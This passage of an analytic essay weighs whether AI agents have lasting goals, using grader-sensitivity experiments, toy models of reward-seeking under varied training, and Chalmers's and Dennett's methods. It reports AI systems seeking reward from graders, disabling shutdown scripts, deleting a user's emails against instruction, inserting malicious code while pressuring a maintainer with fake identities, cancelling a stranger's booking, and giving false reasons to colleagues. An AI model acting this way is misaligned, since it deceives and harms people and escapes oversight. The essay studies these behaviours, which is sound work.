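| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
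| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

On the log-odds scale, the gap grows from about 0.7 to about 4.2. A second task, in which the model has an incentive to falsify reports, gave a similar pattern. The late copy looks like the more honest model if you test it only when it believes honesty is rewarded.

Training models to cheat on tests also made them more sensitive to the grader. For gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader in one coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15.

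This is the best evidence so far that something like an aim carries over from one kind of task to another. The same concern with the grader affects both punctuation and promises, which are otherwise unrelated. But Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on particular kinds of task. A model might reason about graders when coding but not in ordinary conversation. The copies of o3 had also received no safety training, so the results don't show how the released product behaves.

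Even a strong reward-seeker may have no aim beyond its current task, like the barrister who wants only to win each case. A goal-pursuer in the full sense might accept a poor score now to bring about a later outcome. Højmark and colleagues distinguish a model that values approval for itself from one that seeks approval to protect another objective, for example by avoiding changes to its own training. Their experiment can't separate the two, because both kinds of model follow the grader.

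A model that seeks approval only as a means to another goal should stop seeking it once graders can no longer affect that goal. If researchers found models doing this and working towards the same outcome in unrelated tasks, it would be strong evidence for the missing premise that models have lasting goals. If the models pursued no common outcome once graders lost that influence, it would favour the view that their aims rarely extend beyond the current task.

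### Does varied training help or hurt?

Companies train their models on a growing variety of tasks, and people disagree about how this affects the models' goals. Thorstad argues that broader experience makes mistakes rarer, such as when a simple agent learns to collect keys in a game about opening chests. That agent has seen only one sort of game. Højmark and colleagues point out that variety might not fix reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model that correctly guesses each grader's criteria will score well on every new task, so its scores give training no basis for correcting it.

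A blog post, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to argue that variety could even make reward-seeking more likely. Sort a model's attempts at a task into those that reason about the grader and those that rely on a local skill, meaning some method specific to that task. Suppose that reasoning about the grader succeeds 60% of the time and the local skill 50%, and that each round of training multiplies the odds of using an approach by its relative success. If a fifth of attempts start out reasoning about the grader, the odds go from 0.25 to 0.3, and the share rises from 20% to about 23%. (The numbers are invented, and real training is messier.)

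On a single task, the local skill may also reach 60% with enough practice, and reasoning about the grader then stops spreading. But if the same amount of training covers a hundred different tasks, each local skill gets about a hundredth of the practice. Reasoning about the grader still gets practice on every task, provided that what a model learns about one grader helps with the next. In simulations, enough variety in tasks let reward-seeking overtake the local skills even when it started out very rare.

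The post says not to take the details too seriously. The model assumes that every attempt falls into one of the two categories, and that practising one approach never improves the other. The conclusion also depends on reward-seeking starting with some advantage and transferring at least as well as other skills do. A commenter noted that arithmetic transfers between tasks too, and nobody worries about that. Varied training could therefore favour honest general skills over narrow tricks and grader-watching.

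The arithmetic in the example is a simple case of the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread through a population. If z is a trait, w is reproductive success and a bar marks an average, then

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

The covariance term measures selection, in which a trait spreads if those who have it do better. The other term covers changes in the trait as it passes from one generation to the next. The numbers above give a covariance of 0.016 and an average success of 0.52, which, without such changes, produces the same rise of about three percentage points. A trait can spread without causing success, as long as it occurs alongside something that does.

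*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested whether the equation describes real models by training a language model on school maths problems and tracking patterns of activity inside it. A pattern's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its later change, though the size and course of the change varied. This supports the equation, but a pattern of activity during a maths problem is very different from a goal.

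In December, researchers from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more general account. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that more varied training, with computing power held fixed, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

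Researchers could test this prediction against Thorstad's by training copies of one model with the same computing power, some on a few kinds of task and others on hundreds, and then giving every copy the test with the invented documents. If the copies with more varied training followed the grader more, then varied training, the usual remedy for narrow goals, would be producing a broader one. Thorstad's optimism about broad training would have some experimental support if those copies followed the grader less.

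## How can both claims be tested without the word "agent"?

Both predictions about varied training can be stated without the word "agent". One is that models with broader training will follow the grader more, and the other is that they won't. Much of the wider dispute could be restated in the same way. The philosopher David Chalmers describes a procedure for this in *Verbal Disputes* (2011).

### Banning the word

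Chalmers starts with a story from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving, so that the trunk is always between them. His companions argue about whether he goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel were, so distinguishing the two meanings resolves the dispute.

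Most disputes are only partly about words. To find the part that isn't, Chalmers proposes a "method of elimination":

1. Ban the disputed word.
2. Using the words that remain, look for a sentence that the parties still disagree about and that was part of their original dispute.
3. If you find one, argue about that instead. If you can't, the dispute was probably only about the word.

A sentence is part of the original dispute, roughly, if reasonable people who agreed on it would also agree on the original question. People who disagree about whether a man is a murderer can drop the word and still disagree about whether he stabbed the victim, but those who argue over whether Pluto is a planet may agree about everything else. Chalmers makes an exception for words so basic that people can't raise the issue without them, which may be true of "good". "Agent" is not that basic, because each of its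 meanings in AI can be defined in other words.

When people define a word differently, Chalmers also suggests replacing it with two new ones. Here, "agent₁" could mean a language model in a loop with tools, and "agent₂" could mean a system that pursues goals. Both sides accept that companies sell agents₁, and the classical takeover argument is about agents₂. Alarmed people assume that today's agents₁ are agents₂, or soon will be, and dismissive people assume that they aren't and won't be.

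*(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* warns that anyone who calls a philosophical debate merely verbal bears a heavy burden of proof, because they are accusing careful people of arguing about nothing. The dispute over AI agents isn't merely verbal, because people can still disagree about whether agents₁ are agents₂.

### Grading systems instead of labelling them

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade systems on four scales, each running from 0 to 5.

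Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. A system at level 3 does most tasks alone but needs a person for critical decisions. It would move to a higher level if it reliably made those decisions itself in some settings. Efficacy is the power to change the world, and it depends on how much the system can change and how much its surroundings matter. An automated financial adviser that only recommends trades would move to a higher level if somebody let it place them.

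Goal complexity is how elaborate a goal the system can pursue. At level 2, it follows a single aim through a long series of steps. It would reach level 4 if it could balance and order many subgoals, some of them difficult, and level 5 if it could also generate its own goals without limit. Generality is the range of tasks a system can do, so success at an unfamiliar kind of work would raise it.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give four examples:

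| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car has the highest autonomy and efficacy of the four, but hardly anybody fears that it will seize power, because it can only drive. The grades also depend on how a system is set up. Adding tools or memory to the same model can raise them, so you can't grade an AI product by looking at the model alone.

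The scales have two weaknesses for this purpose. The efficacy scale covers simulated, physical and "mediated" surroundings, where "mediated" means that the system affects the world only through people. A program that breaks into another company's servers doesn't clearly fit any of these. More seriously, no scale measures whether a system keeps an aim after its task ends. A system could reach level 4 on goal complexity and still drop all its subgoals when the run stops.

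Autonomy can be divided further into three kinds. A system has autonomy in planning if it chooses steps that nobody specified and finds others when something blocks it. A group of systems has autonomy in organising if its members divide up work and share results in a way nobody designed. A system has autonomy in choosing goals if it works towards an outcome that nobody assigned and that doesn't serve any assigned task.

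The Hugging Face attack is clear evidence of autonomy in planning and good evidence of autonomy in organising. It isn't evidence of autonomy in choosing goals, because the AIs' projects still seemed to serve the test. OpenAI could test the evidence for organising by fixing its security mistakes, then giving many copies of a model separate tasks and a safe message board. If the copies organised themselves again, weak security would explain the break-in but not the organisation.

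The takeover argument works even if a person typed in the goal, so you would also need to know whether a system keeps pursuing an aim after the task ends, whoever supplied the aim.

### An alarmed sentence

In his March commentary, Krueger wrote that "AI systems are literally going rogue, disobeying instructions, and resisting shutdown." The sentence makes several claims, and they fare differently once you ban "rogue":

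| Krueger's words | Restated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "going rogue" | They do things their operators didn't authorise | Fact |
| "going rogue" | They escape their operators' control and work to stay out of reach | Open question |
| "disobeying instructions" | They do things their instructions forbid | Fact |
| "resisting shutdown" | In tests, some disable a shutdown script in order to finish a task | Fact |
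| "resisting shutdown" | They would also do so with no task left to finish | Open question |

The restated facts also need to include how many systems they cover, because "AI systems" could mean a few models in a few tests or most of the models in use. In Krueger's example of disobedience, the AI system that deleted Summer Yue's emails later admitted breaking an instruction not to act without her approval. The admission shows that the system could recognise the violation afterwards, but it is weak evidence of why the system deleted the emails.

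A fair rewrite of Krueger's claim would be: "Some language models with tools have done things their instructions forbade, and in tests some have disabled a shutdown script to finish a task." This is still worrying, and people can check it. It leaves out the word "literally" and the suggestion that all these events come from a single underlying change, the machines turning against us. To argue for that, Krueger would need separate evidence of a common aim.

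### A dismissive sentence

*'Going rogue'* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes Anil Seth, the consciousness researcher who later compared agents to water on a slope. Seth said of "the Anthropic case" that the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Ahmed doesn't specify which case Seth meant, but describes one from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model. In the most serious episode, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it. A human maintainer noticed and refused.

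Whether Seth's sentence is true here depends on what "told" means. If it means that people asked for these particular actions, the sentence is false, because the institute said the behaviour appeared "without specific prompting".

The claim is much closer to the truth if "told" means that people had assigned a task such actions might serve. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) notes that the largest real-world incidents of 2026, including the institute's, all involved AI systems that already had an adversarial task, such as a hacking test. It also mentions an everyday exception, in which a man asked his AI assistant whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and it cancelled another member's reservation. He hadn't requested this, and the assistant couldn't undo it.

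"Told" could also mean that people built and trained the system, and that everything it did followed from that. This is true, but it is also true of a pocket calculator and would be true of any AI that took over the world, so it doesn't help distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones.

Without "agents", "just" and "exactly", the sentence might become "People gave the models an adversarial task, and while working on it the models did harmful things that nobody had specifically requested." "Exactly" is false, and "just" adds no fact, only the suggestion that nothing else needs explaining. We don't know how often models would do such things during ordinary work, but the gym case suggests that they sometimes would.

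The models may also have misunderstood their situation. Taraz and colleagues write that the institute's report describes models that repeatedly reasoned they might be in a simulation and explained away evidence that they were dealing with real people.

### What is left to disagree about

Krueger and Seth could probably each accept both rewritten sentences. They also agree that controlling these systems is hard. In a post that Ahmed quotes, Seth complained that phrases such as "going rogue" make control "much harder than it already is".

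The two sides also partly agree on policy. Newport and Boudry doubt that today's AI systems have aims of their own, but both would restrict agents that run unsupervised for long periods. Krueger wants a much stronger restriction, a worldwide halt to advanced AI development.

You don't need any view about goals to support limits on running AI programs unsupervised. *AI agents are getting more capable, but reliability is lagging* (Kahn, 2026) describes research finding that agents' reliability isn't improving as fast as their capabilities. A program that makes a serious mistake once in a hundred steps is a nuisance if somebody checks each step. If it ran unchecked for a thousand steps with the password to a company's servers, it would make about ten serious mistakes.

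Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on how researchers study human-like failures in AI, help to explain why people can agree on precautions without agreeing on causes. They separate three kinds of evidence:

- **Behavioural evidence** shows what a model does in a particular set-up. It can be enough to justify monitoring and further investigation.
- **Functional evidence** shows that the behaviour reliably causes some harmful effect in realistic conditions. It strengthens the case for restricting a product.
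- **Causal evidence** shows why the behaviour happens, and requires experiments that rule out other explanations. People need it if they want to rely on a system in conditions very different from those in which they tested it.

Readers tend to take words such as "self-preservation" as causal claims, even when a study has only behavioural evidence. Gupta and colleagues want researchers to define such words by what they can observe. "Deception", for example, could mean systematically producing outputs that make an evaluator less accurate. Such definitions still leave researchers some discretion. When Gupta and colleagues scored the same model answers using different automated judges and cut-offs, the share they counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

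One objection to this approach is that waiting for strong evidence could be disastrous, as it was with tobacco. Gupta and colleagues reply that it can be right to act on uncertain evidence but never to describe it as settled. On that view, Krueger could call for a halt on the grounds that takeover is possible, without saying that the debate "can now be laid to rest".

Without the word "agent", the main factual dispute that remains is roughly whether, if companies keep training language models on longer and more varied tasks, some of those models will work towards the same outcome across unrelated jobs, gather resources for it and resist people who get in the way.

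This question passes Chalmers's test fairly well. If everyone agreed that the answer was yes, Boudry would have to give up most of his case, because he says AI systems lack drives that persist across situations. Krueger would lose most of his argument about an AI takeover if the agreed answer was no, though he could still object to autonomous weapons. Their disagreement about policy also depends heavily on the answer, since limits on unsupervised runs might be enough if models' aims end with their tasks.

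### Is "goal" any clearer than "agent"?

An obvious objection is that removing "agent" only moves the ambiguity to other words. In the rewrite of Krueger's sentence, models disabled a script "in order to" finish a task, and the remaining question is whether they will "work towards" an outcome. Someone who thinks that software can't have goals will object to these phrases too. Chalmers's method lets you ban them as well and try again. But if you ban every word for purpose, you are left with long lists of prompts and commands, and neither side can easily use those to say what it believes.

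In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) gives a reason to keep such words. He describes three ways of predicting what something will do. The physical stance uses its composition and the laws of physics. The design stance assumes that it will work as designed, which is how you know when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. The intentional stance treats it as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will do whatever serves those wants.

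You could take the intentional stance towards anything. Dennett's example is the lectern in front of him, which might believe that it is at the centre of the civilised world and want to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but everyone knew that already, so the supposed beliefs and desires add nothing. Attributing beliefs and desires to a person or a chess computer, however, often allows predictions that nobody could make in practice by any other method. Dennett argues that you are free to take the stance or not, but that how well it works is an objective fact.

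A description of the loop belongs to the design stance. From it, you can predict that the harness will return the result of each command, but very little about which command the model will request next. In their main experiment, for example, Taraz and colleagues put AI assistants in charge of assigning work in a simulated company, with only a broad instruction to handle it. Private messages showed that two employees, Alice and Carol, each refused to work with their colleague Bob because of repeated harassment. One of them had to work with him, and the other assistants kept asking for reasons.

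If you suppose that Alice's assistant wants to keep her away from Bob without revealing why, you would expect it to claim the other job and perhaps invent an excuse. You couldn't predict what it would do just from knowing how the loop works. Of 140 assistants running on open-weight models, 135 tried to avoid Bob, and 107 of those gave false or misleading reasons.

The experiment also shows how to correct a wrongly attributed goal. The assistants revealed the secret about 71% of the time when nobody had mentioned confidentiality and about 1% of the time after a strong instruction to protect it. You would predict these rates much better by supposing that the assistants cared about secrecy mainly when told to than by supposing that they simply wanted to protect their users' secrets.

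Dennett's answer works less well when we know little about a system's possible goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can usually guess an animal's main drives, such as feeding and fleeing, and then infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, we are often unsure about both its goals and its beliefs. If it gives a false answer, it may be trying to mislead us or it may be mistaken, and we can make either explanation fit by changing what we assume about its goals and beliefs.

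*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) adds that the same behaviour can fit many different goals. A mouse that runs through a maze to some cheese may want that piece, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. If the maze contains no cheese, a mouse looking for it may behave just like one wandering at random. The paper concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that attempts to measure it show only how well a particular model of goals fits the system.

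This matters less than it seems for everyday purposes. *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), the computer scientist John McCarthy's response to an early version of the essay, argues that concepts such as belief make sense only within approximate theories, and that demanding precise definitions destroys them for no good reason. You can set a trap for a mouse without knowing exactly which cheese it wants. Dennett accepts that two interpretations of the same person may be equally good, with no fact about which is right.

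The takeover dispute, however, can depend on this kind of difference. Suppose one person says that the Hugging Face attackers wanted to pass their test, and another says that they wanted high scores from any grader they met. Both descriptions fit the attack about equally well, so that fit can't show which is right, but they imply different behavior on the same model's next job. An experiment like the one with invented documents about graders could help. It will be much harder to test the claim that a model cooperates only until people can no longer stop it, because the most direct test would be to let the model reach that point.
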